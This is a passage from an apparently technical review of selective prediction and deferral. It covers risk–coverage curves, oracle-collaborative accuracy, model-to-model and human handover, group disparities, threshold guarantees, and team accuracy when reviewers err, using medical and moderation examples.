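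The table also shows why single points are hard to compare. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four. If a perfect reviewer settled the questions that each model declined, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach 70% and GPT-5 would reach 56%. But the reviewer would settle 33% of the questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7% for GPT-5, and these data don't show how the two would compare if the reviewer settled the same share for each.

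Kalai and colleagues next put the scoring rule into the questions. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. When the stated penalty was 0, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

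Repeating the test with several targets gives several points on a risk–coverage curve. This curve isn't quite the same as one from a confidence score, because the model writes new answers each time. The model might decline a question at a target of 0.5 and answer it wrongly at 0.75, so the proof that OC-Acc can't fall doesn't apply.

The *Nature* paper reports that the check helped at every penalty, including 0, once the questions stated the scoring. But the procedure was different at 0, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. At a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the questions didn't mention scoring, so the penalty itself accounts for most of the change in incentive. Stating it makes the test fairer, since a model can't match a threshold it hasn't been given. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state one. The experiment also doesn't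 show whether developers who adopted such scores would end up with models that hallucinate less.

### Training on the risk–coverage curve

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used the AURC as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An earlier variant also asks the model to state its confidence, and encourages calibration by subtracting the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

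Luo and colleagues instead pool 1,536 answers, 32 to each of 48 questions, and rank them by stated confidence. A right answer earns, and a wrong answer loses, the weight that an error at that rank would have in the AURC. In a batch of ten, the most confident answer would gain 2.93 points if right and lose 2.93 if wrong, while the least confident would gain or lose 0.10. The AURC only penalises errors, but Luo and colleagues also reward right answers because otherwise a lucky guess would count the same as a confident right answer. The model doesn't abstain during training. The operator sets a threshold on its stated confidence afterwards.

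The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained on questions that require combining several facts. The last column gives results on six other question sets, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training reward | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Calibration error | AURC on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
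| Right answers and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| AURC weights | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The calibration reward produced by far the best calibration but not the best ranking. Rewarding only right answers made the ranking on unfamiliar questions slightly worse than it was without training.

The trained models had similar accuracy when they answered everything, so the improvement came mainly from better ranking. Luo and colleagues also compared the three models on just the questions that all of them got right or all of them got wrong. With the AURC reward, average stated confidence was 0.37 higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. The difference was 0.06 with the calibration reward and 0.02 with the usual reward.

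The results on medical exam questions were less impressive. The trained models had an overall accuracy of 57% to 59%, and Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that would give 75% accuracy on the questions answered. They set it on half of the questions and tested it on the other 1,273. The model trained with the usual reward couldn't reach 75% at any threshold. In the test, the model trained with the calibration reward missed the target, with 13 of 18 answers right (72.2%), and the one trained with the AURC reward met it, with 30 of 38 (78.9%). These two models answered only 1.4% and 3.0% of the test questions. If one more of the calibrated model's 18 answers had been right, it would have met the target too. The 95% interval for 30 out of 38 is roughly 63% to 90%, so these samples are too small to tell which model is more reliable at its threshold.

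### Handing over to a second model

A model can also hand its doubtful cases to another model, which is cheaper than asking a person. Researchers can then check the oracle assumption directly, because they can easily collect the second model's answers for every case.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of randomised medical trials. Given a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, the model decides whether the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or showed no significant difference. Li then tested what would happen if the model deferred its least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B-it, a Google model almost eight times as large and not trained on this task. On 1,218 test questions, the small model alone had an accuracy of 0.9269 and the large one 0.8752.

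| Share deferred | Least confident answers deferred | Random answers deferred (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9269 | 0.9269 |
| 10% | 0.9335 | 0.9218 |
| 20% | 0.9171 | 0.9166 |
| 30% | 0.8966 | 0.9114 |
| 50% | 0.8768 | 0.9011 |
| All | 0.8752 | 0.8752 |

Deferring 10% gained 8 right answers, but Li didn't calculate an interval for this difference and doesn't claim an improvement. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 10%, and at 30% and 50% it was lower than if the small model had deferred at random.

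Oracle-collaborative accuracy (OC-Acc) counts every deferred question as correct, so deferring more questions cannot lower it. When the small model deferred 20% of the questions, it got 25 of the remaining 975 wrong, for an OC-Acc of 0.979. The actual accuracy of the two models together was 0.917, because the large model got 76 of the 243 deferred questions wrong.

In general, the accuracy of the pair is

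Acc + α × (second model's accuracy on the deferred cases − first model's accuracy on them).

For an oracle, the second model's accuracy is 1, and the formula becomes the identity for OC-Acc. Here, the published figures imply that the large model got 167 of the 243 deferred questions right, while the small model would have got 179. The small model's confidence score identified most of its errors, since 64 of the 89 were among the deferred questions, but those questions were hard for the large model too. Over the whole test, the large model got 63 fewer questions right than the small one, and the half of the questions on which the small model was less confident accounted for 61 of that difference.

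A better rule for choosing which questions to defer could have raised accuracy to at most 0.9573, by deferring exactly the 37 of the small model's 89 errors that the large model got right. The large model was also wrong on 100 questions that the small model got right. Li calls this limit the "oracle", but it assumes a perfect choice of questions rather than a perfect reviewer.

Li's released model does not defer any questions. Li decided this before training it, because deferring 10% of questions to a large model had lowered an earlier version's accuracy from 0.9409 to 0.9294. The large model also cost about eight times as much per question. It had no task-specific training and ran with its reasoning mode off, so deferring to a stronger model might well have been worthwhile.

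### Agents that ask for help

Deferral did help in *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), where the large model was better at the task than the small one. *ReDAct* studies agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the small model proposes an action, and if its token probabilities show too much uncertainty, the large model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice tasks so that the small model alone would trigger about five handovers per task. The table shows results on 400 simulated household chores described in text, with perplexity (the average log-probability of the tokens, with its sign reversed) as the uncertainty score.

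| Who chooses the actions | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B (small model) | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Small model, with random steps to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Small model, with uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 (large model) | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The small model matched the large one while handing over only about 15% of its steps. However, handing over random steps produced about 70% of the improvement. The remaining 3.8-point gain is not conclusive by itself, given standard errors of 2.6 and 1.1 points, but Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random handover for every pair of models. In a second environment, a grid with a locked door, the same pair completed 95.0% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for the small model alone and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

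An evaluator can't calculate an agent's OC-Acc by marking the deferred steps in a log as correct, because a better action at step 5 would have led to a different step 6. Piatrashyn and colleagues therefore ran every combination and counted completed tasks. The dependence between steps also affects when the small model hands over. On the household chores, its uncertainty rose as a run went wrong, so handovers came late, when the large model had a long history to process. This made the handovers more expensive than random ones.

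### Counting the cost of review

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare the costs of errors and human reviews in content moderation. A language model decides whether a post breaks a rule, and a second, much simpler model predicts whether that decision is right. The predictor uses token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it reported a lack of evidence or an unclear rule. If the predicted chance of being right is too low, the case goes to a human reviewer. Bachar and colleagues estimated that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost through undetected errors.

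For GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, the paper reports that trusting every decision would cost $127, choosing cases for review by the best single confidence score would cost $132, and choosing them with the paper's predictor would cost $38. The predictor sent 148 cases to reviewers, compared with 331 for the single score.

These savings are too large because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error, since the reviewer fixed it, and then also subtracts that cost from the cost of the review. The formula therefore makes a review look worthwhile once the chance of an error passes 32%, but by Chow's rule the threshold should be 64%.

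The published figures allow a rough correction. The test set contained 135 errors, so an error costs about $0.94 and a review about $0.60. The reported cost of $38 implies that the 148 reviews caught about 95 errors and missed 40. The reviews cost $89 and the missed errors $38, for a total of $127, which is no cheaper than trusting every decision. For the other six language models tested on these texts, the corrected cost is above $127. These estimates assume, as Bachar and colleagues do, that reviewers catch every error they receive.

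The predictor is still a better way to choose cases than the single score, whose corrected cost is about $229. About 64% of the cases it sent to reviewers were errors, compared with 31% for the single score. But when a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, a review efficiency of 64% only breaks even.

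## What can a good curve hide, even if reviewers never err?

Even if the radiologist who reads a classifier's rejected scans is always right, patients still receive the classifier's mistakes on the scans it answers. OC-Acc counts these mistakes but doesn't show whether they are missed cancers or false alarms, or whether they fall mostly on one group of patients. It also comes from a finished test set, whereas a hospital has to choose a threshold before it sees next month's scans and find enough radiologists to read the rejected ones.

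### Missed cancers and false alarms

Accuracy weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. When cancer is rare, a classifier also tends to be most confident about healthy patients, so rejecting many cases can leave it classifying almost only healthy patients. The table shows this for 100 invented scans, 10 of them from patients with cancer.

| Scans rejected | Cancers found by the classifier | Cancers it misses | False alarms | Healthy patients cleared | Selective accuracy | OC-Acc |
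|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 74 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 58 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With 40 scans rejected, the classifier labels every remaining scan "healthy" and misses the two cancers among them. The radiologist finds the other eight. Without rejection, the classifier missed four, so rejection helps, but the system still misses a fifth of the cancers despite an OC-Acc of 0.98.

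*Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) replaces accuracy on the vertical axis with precision or recall. Among the answered cases, precision is the share of "cancer" answers that are right, and recall is the share of cancers the classifier finds. In the table, recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and then to 0. Precision rises from 0.43 to 0.67 and is then undefined, because the classifier no longer answers "cancer".

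Fischer and Wollstadt tested the curves on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. At high rejection rates, accuracy kept rising while precision and recall fell. Precision and accuracy were similar up to about 20% rejection, but the recall curve already had a different shape. They conclude that accuracy–rejection curves are unsuitable for imbalanced data. But the curves differ most at high rejection rates, where the evidence is weak because few patients remain. At 80% rejection there are only about 29, perhaps nine of them with malignant tumours.

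Recall among the answered cases can also mislead. It falls to 0 in the invented example even though the whole system misses fewer cancers than before. With a perfect reviewer, the share of all cancers missed can't rise as the classifier rejects more, for the same reason that OC-Acc can't fall. A hospital needs both this share, which covers all patients, and the recall, which covers only those who get an automatic answer.

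Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, pooled 39,970 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They marked the more severe grades as critical because those patients need treatment. For each image, they drew 30 predictions from a network whose weights vary at random, and they compared ways of choosing which images to defer. They plotted coverage against the miss rate, which is the share of answered critical images that the network graded as safe.

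| Score used for deferring | Miss rate at 80% coverage | Average miss rate over all coverages |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement among the 30 predictions, all grades | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Variance of the critical grades' probabilities | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The same variance, divided by twice the average probability | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The network's overall accuracy of 80% does not reveal miss rates this high. When the highest class probability is used to decide which images to reject, the average miss rate over all coverages is far above the miss rate at 80% coverage, so the miss rate must rise as the network rejects more images, as in the invented example.

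The division in the last row matters because critical grades are rare. A grade with an average probability of 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the predictions disagree, so raw variance understates doubt about the grades that matter. But the advantage depended on how Toure and Stephens generated the predictions. When they used dropout, the same score averaged 0.42, almost the same as general disagreement at 0.43, and another of their scores did best at 0.20.

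Some users don't need labels. A lender, for example, may want to rank applicants by risk. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) abstain on a band of risk scores, chosen to raise the AUROC among the remaining applicants. Dropping a defaulter with a low risk score helps because the model had rated that person less risky than many people who repaid. In their experiments, this method worked better than choosing rejections to improve accuracy.

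### Groups that benefit less

A curve for all patients can rise while accuracy falls for some of them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues measured this effect and, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, proved the conditions under which it happens. Their account for the Stanford AI Lab describes five data sets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In chest X-rays, the clue is a chest drain, which doctors use to treat fluid around the lungs. Many patients with fluid have a drain and most patients without fluid don't, so a network can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid.

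Jones and colleagues split each data set into groups according to whether the clue was right. Overall accuracy rose in all five as the classifiers abstained more. Accuracy in the worst group did not keep up:

- For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it fell.
- For chest X-rays, toxic comments and bird species, it sometimes fell and never rose by more than 10 percentage points until so few cases remained that the results were noisy.
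- For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slowly but stayed below 80% until coverage was very low.

These errors escape review because the network makes them with high confidence. A network that relies on drains to detect fluid answers "no fluid" for a patient with fluid and no drain, so the X-ray never reaches the radiologist. These patients are untreated and most need the diagnosis. The chest X-ray result probably overstates how often this happens, because Jones and colleagues picked a subset of the original images in which drains and fluid went together even more closely than in the full set.

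A perfect reviewer can't lower any group's OC-Acc, since the proof that OC-Acc never falls applies to each group separately, but the gap between groups can still widen. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients in one group and 60 of 100 in another. It defers 20 patients from each group, including eight it got wrong in the first and four in the second. Overall OC-Acc rises from 0.75 to 0.81, but the first group rises to 0.98 and the second only to 0.64, so the gap grows from 30 points to 34.

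Jones and colleagues had most success when, before adding abstention, they trained the classifier to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, a method called group DRO. Once the groups had similar accuracy at full coverage, abstention improved them at roughly the same rate. Group DRO requires knowing the relevant groups in advance and labelling every training example with its group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention improves every group if the score satisfies "sufficiency", which in practice means that a given score implies the same chance of being right whichever group a patient belongs to.

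Groups can also differ in how often the classifier abstains. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, whose members then get fewer automatic answers. This does them no harm, and may even help, if a perfect reviewer takes over at once, but they lose the service if the reviewer is slow or there isn't one. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could deliberately use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would prefer not to serve.

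A classifier may abstain more often on one group because that group's cases are harder. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted whether pupils would answer their next question correctly, with a single threshold set for 20% abstention. Abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils with no recorded gender, but by school year they ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The study doesn't treat the difference between years as unfair, because no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its questions explained.

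An operator who wants equal rates anyway can set a threshold for each group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, give a more general method that adjusts any trained classifier to meet chosen limits on abstention and disparity. The adjustment needs only unlabelled data. With enough of it, the limits hold no matter how poor the original classifier is, though accuracy still depends on that classifier.

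Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tried changing the score instead. They used three models that label an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". One confidence score is the top class's raw score, and another is its lead over the runner-up. The coverage gap, in percentage points, is the overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group, at a target coverage of 80%. Of the two data sets, Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and NICO++ shows 60 kinds of object in six settings.

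| Model | Waterbirds: coverage gap, lead → raw score | Waterbirds: change in selective risk | NICO++: change in coverage gap | NICO++: change in selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | +1.9 | −2.6 | +4.1 |
| SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | +1.5 | −4.3 | +3.9 |

On Waterbirds, the background supports the right label when a bird is in its usual habitat, which gives that label a bigger lead, so the models abstain more on birds outside their usual habitat. The raw score depends less on the background. On NICO++, using the raw score gained little and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

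Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether adding random noise would work as well as switching to the raw score. Noise evens out coverage because random rejection affects all groups equally, but it makes the score worse at identifying errors. On NICO++, adding noise to the lead gave OpenAI CLIP a better combination of coverage gap and risk than switching to the raw score did. Without this test, a study could present a score as fair even though it is useless for identifying errors.

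They also prove that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group. This usually conflicts with sufficiency, which requires a given score to imply the same chance of being right in every group. If both conditions held, every group would have the same overall accuracy, because the same chances would be averaged over the same distribution of scores. So if the classifier is more accurate for one group, either coverage or the chance of being right at a given score has to differ between groups.

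These checks cover only the groups that someone has defined. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most methods for fair abstention examine broad groups but not differences between smaller subgroups.

### Unfamiliar data

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, researchers developed a system on one collection of 5,000 images, then applied it to 614 images from another without changing its thresholds. The system sends an image to a radiologist if its five networks disagree too much or if the probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise it advises for or against a needle biopsy.

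| | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancerous versus benign | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent for review | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy suggestions that were for cancers | 95.1% | 62.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a review rate of 83.7% for the new collection, which comes from a stricter set of thresholds.)

The networks disagreed more on the new images, and the review rate doubled, but the system still suggested 221 biopsies, about 83 of them for benign nodules. Part of the drop from 95.1% came from a change in the share of cancers, which made up 71% of the original collection and 38% of the new one. That change alone would have lowered the figure to about 83%. The remaining 20 points or so reflect worse performance on the new images.

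Other measures put familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same test. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count every accepted unfamiliar input as an error, because the classifier has no correct label for it. They use two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the label is correct, and the classifier answers only if both pass their thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. DS-F1 is the highest F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) any pair of thresholds can reach. DS-AURC is the area under a risk–coverage curve that plots the lowest risk any pair of thresholds gives at each coverage of the familiar inputs.

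In one comparison, two networks learned to classify the photographs in CIFAR-100 and were then tested on both photographs and handwritten digits. The network trained on images with patches pasted in from other images was better at spotting the digits but worse at ranking its own mistakes on photographs. The network with standard training scored better on both combined measures. Across the wider tests, a separate familiarity score helped a lot when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but little when they were similar. Similar inputs are the harder problem, and probably the more common one, in a hospital.

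The combined measures use the best thresholds, chosen with the test labels, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. They also depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a classifier accepts 800 familiar images, 16 of them with wrong labels, and a tenth of any unfamiliar ones. With 100 unfamiliar images, its selective risk is 26/810, or 3.2%. With 1,000, it is 116/900, or 12.9%.

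### Setting the threshold in advance

OC-Acc assumes that the classifier defers exactly the budgeted share of cases, but a threshold fixed in advance can miss its target, as the *SelectiveNet* results showed. The thyroid researchers repeated their procedure five times within the original collection, each time setting thresholds on 400 images and testing on 1,000 others. The average review rate was 31.1%, but individual rates ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. A clinic staffed for the average could have had a quarter more scans to review than it planned, even with images from the same source. Ranking each day's cases and reviewing a fixed number would keep the workload steady, but the error rate would vary with the difficulty of that day's cases.

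If the priority is the error rate, a statistical procedure can set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Picking the threshold that just meets the target on past data isn't enough, because that sample may have been lucky. Gogulapati used the following steps on CIFAR-10, with a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. There were 21 for each score.
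2. For each threshold, count the calibration images that the classifier would answer and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, and make it strict enough to allow for trying many rules. With 315 rules and a 5% chance of any limit failing, each one may fail with a probability of only 0.05/315, or about 0.00016.
4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is within the target, choose the one that answers the most images. If there are none, answer nothing.

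With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the best score answered 84.8% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%. The error rate was well below 5% because the target applies to an upper limit on the error rate, which is higher than the rate observed in calibration. With 250 calibration images, a score based on distance from the training examples couldn't meet the target at any threshold. Small samples make the target hard to meet because even a classifier that makes no errors has to answer at least 171 calibration images before the upper limit drops to 5%. For a single rule fixed in advance, 59 would be enough.

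Geifman and El-Yaniv published an algorithm of this kind in 2017. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied it to programs that identify molecules from mass spectra, and allowed a failure probability of 0.001. The algorithm assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning the calibration cases and the new ones could swap places without changing any probabilities. The thyroid system's new collection would violate this assumption. Repeated measurements can also be a problem. The molecule test set has 17,556 spectra from 2,998 molecules, and if a program tends to get all the spectra of one molecule right or all of them wrong, the test set contains less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

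The guarantee covers the average error rate among answered cases. It doesn't limit the chance of error for a particular patient, and a 5% limit overall is compatible with a 30% error rate in a small group. An operator could run the same procedure for that group alone, or for missed cancers alone, but would then need as many calibration cases of that kind as the overall guarantee required. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many cases the classifier rejects, so a classifier could meet the error limit and still send radiologists more cases than they can handle.

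### Hours, queues and wrong labels

A review budget is set as a number of cases, but a hospital's expense depends on how many hours the reviews take. Suppose two classifiers each defer 100 scans and reach the same OC-Acc. One defers blurred images that a radiologist can send back in two minutes each, which takes a little over three hours in total. The other defers subtle images that take 12 minutes each, or 20 hours in total. Deferred cases are likely to take longer than average to review, because cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. The *ReDAct* agents had a similar problem, since handovers triggered by uncertainty cost more than random ones.

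Delay grows faster than workload. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times are both random, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(m − a) hours, where m is the average number of cases a reviewer can handle per hour and a is the average number that arrive. A radiologist who can read 12 scans an hour returns a result after 20 minutes on average if 9 arrive each hour, and after an hour if 11 do. If more than 12 arrive, the queue keeps growing. Lykouris and Weng (2024) model this kind of delay in content moderation, where a harmful post may stay online while it waits for review. OC-Acc counts a deferred post as correct however late the decision comes.

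Finally, the oracle's answers are the test set's labels, and some of those are wrong, which explains some of the confident "errors" on CIFAR-10. Suppose a classifier assigns one of two possible labels to each of 1,000 X-rays. According to the test set, it gets 100 wrong, and 60 of those are among the 200 it defers. Accuracy is 0.90 and OC-Acc is 0.96, so review appears to add six points.

Now suppose that in 20 of those 60 cases the classifier was right and the label was wrong. The classifier's real accuracy is then 0.92. A reviewer who knows the truth would still bring the total to 0.96, a gain of four points. But if the labels came from radiologists like those who will review the cases, the reviewers may well repeat the same 20 mistakes and overrule the classifier where it was right. The real accuracy after review would then be 0.94, a gain of two points.

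## How accurate is the team when the reviewer makes mistakes?

OC-Acc counts every deferred case as correct, but a real reviewer gets some of them wrong. Let e(α) be the reviewer's error rate on the cases that a classifier defers at a review budget of α. The reviewer's mistakes are then a share α × e(α) of all cases, and OC-Acc overstates the team's accuracy by exactly that share. Since OC-Acc is Acc + α × RE(α), subtracting the share gives

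team accuracy = Acc + α × (RE(α) − e(α)).

In the ten-case example at α = 0.3, review efficiency is 0.67. If the radiologist errs on 40% of deferred X-rays, team accuracy is 0.70 + 0.3 × (0.67 − 0.40) = 0.78 on average, compared with an OC-Acc of 0.90.

This is the formula for Li's pair of language models, rewritten with error rates. Review helps only if e(α) is below RE(α). A radiologist who got more than two-thirds of the deferred X-rays wrong would lower the team's accuracy below the classifier's own 0.70, but OC-Acc would still be 0.90.

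### Cases that are hard for both

A hospital is more likely to know a radiologist's error rate on all X-rays than on the ones a particular classifier defers, but using the overall rate can overstate the team's accuracy. Suppose the overall rate is 15%. Putting 0.15 into the formula gives a team accuracy of 0.855. But if the radiologist's error rate is 40% on the three deferred X-rays and about 4% on the other seven, the overall rate is still 15% and the team's accuracy is only 0.78. This team is more accurate than the classifier alone but less accurate than the radiologist, who would score 0.85 reading all ten X-rays alone.

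Several studies have measured whether people and models struggle with the same cases. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin lesions. All five got the same 823 images wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have had three such images in common at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the images that the networks consistently got wrong and 80 that every network got right. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested AI models on cancers that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screening. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* looked at neck scans on which two radiologists disagreed about a fracture.

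| Who was tested | Hard cases | Errors on hard cases | Errors on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | Lesions all networks got wrong | 70% | 34% |
| AI for neck fractures | Scans on which radiologists disagreed | 40% | about 6% |
| AI for mammograms (better of two models) | Cancers two radiologists missed | 17% | 10% |

The dermatology comparison exaggerates how much dermatologists' accuracy would differ between hard and easy images in a clinic, because it compares only the images the networks classified worst with those they classified best. The mix of diseases doesn't explain the difference, since the dermatologists recognised a smaller share of the hard images than of the easy ones for all eight diagnoses. In mammography, the AI and the radiologists had only a mild tendency to find the same cases hard, and the AI found most of the cancers that both radiologists had missed.

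In the pilot study *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI did badly on seven of 30 mammograms and most radiologists erred on six. One mammogram was in both groups, about what chance would produce if the errors were unrelated. With only 30 mammograms, though, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed.

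A model's errors overlap less with a person's than with another model's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four AI models to spot synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between a person's correctness and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, while between two models it was 0.66 to 0.84. A second model is therefore likely to catch fewer of the first model's errors than you would expect from its overall accuracy.

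Shared difficulty can use up most of the benefit of review. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) considered a model that judges whether a contract supports a given statement. The model was wrong on 11.3% of test cases, and legal experts scored only 34.2% on a sample of these. If the model deferred exactly its own errors, OC-Acc would be 100%, but by the paper's estimate the team would reach 92.6%. (The estimate treats the experts' F1-score as an accuracy and assumes that the sample is typical.)

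In content moderation, the label is often a majority vote. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, a moderator drawn at random from the same raters will contradict the label 40% of the time. The error rate after deferral therefore depends on how many contested comments the model sends to moderators. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap general-purpose model on 142,658 comments and found that its uncertainty had almost no correlation with disagreement among raters (−0.04), whereas the uncertainty of specialist toxicity models did track disagreement. A specialist model would therefore probably send moderators more of the comments they disagree on, which raises e(α) even if the model ranks its own errors well.

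### Two models that swap places

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 X-rays right and defer 200. Model P mostly defers X-rays that are too blurred for anyone to read reliably. Model Q mostly defers clear X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner, which the model tends to misclassify but a radiologist can read reliably.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors among the 200 deferred | 80 | 60 |
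| Model errors let through | 20 | 40 |
| OC-Acc | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Radiologist's errors on the 200 deferred | 70 | 10 |
| Team accuracy | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Model P flags more of its own mistakes, so it has the higher OC-Acc. It also has the better AUGRC if its ranking is better at other budgets too. But the reviewer's team with Model Q is four points more accurate than the team with Model P. Failure AUROC and the area under any rejection curve can't show this difference because they don't use the reviewer's answers.

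### Counting shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals collect those answers before adopting a language model. In their "paired-error audit", clinicians diagnose each case without help, the model diagnoses it from the same information, and the hospital counts how often both were right, only one was wrong, or both were wrong. The share of cases where both were wrong is called the double-fault rate.

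In the worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician therefore errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, about half the observed rate. For the team formula, the clinician's error rate is 1.5/7.5 = 20% on cases the model gets wrong and 8.0/92.5 ≈ 9% on cases it gets right.

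The double-fault rate also sets a ceiling, since no rule for choosing between the two answers can exceed an accuracy of 98.5% here. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports such a ceiling for judging 89 research pitches. The AI was right on 56 and the majority of experts on 37, but at least one was right on 69, which puts the ceiling at 77.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 19 pitches, and the actual number was 20. Reaching the ceiling requires picking the correct answer every time the two disagree, and the paper doesn't offer a rule for that.

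An audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest accepting a model only if the whole confidence interval for the double-fault rate is below 1.2 times the expected rate. At the error rates in their example, a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The clinicians and the model also have to answer without access to each other's diagnoses. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

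To evaluate deferral, the hospital would also need to record which cases the model would defer to the reviewer, because a shared error matters differently on a deferred case than on an answered one. Even then, reviewers may decide differently when they know the model has abstained, as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found with clinicians.

### A better rule for deferring

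Let m be the model's chance of being wrong on a particular X-ray and h the radiologist's. Let k be the price of a review, measured so that an error costs 1. Answering costs m on average and deferring costs k + h, so the model should defer when

m − h > k.

Chow's rule is the special case in which h is the same for every X-ray, with k + h as the penalty for a rejection.

Suppose k = 0.05. On a blurred X-ray with m = 0.45 and h = 0.42, the difference is only 0.03, so a review isn't worth its price. On a clear X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, with m = 0.20 and h = 0.04, the difference is 0.16 and the model should defer. Ranking by the model's confidence would send the blurred one first. (The best choice for the blurred X-ray is probably to take another picture, which the rule doesn't consider.)

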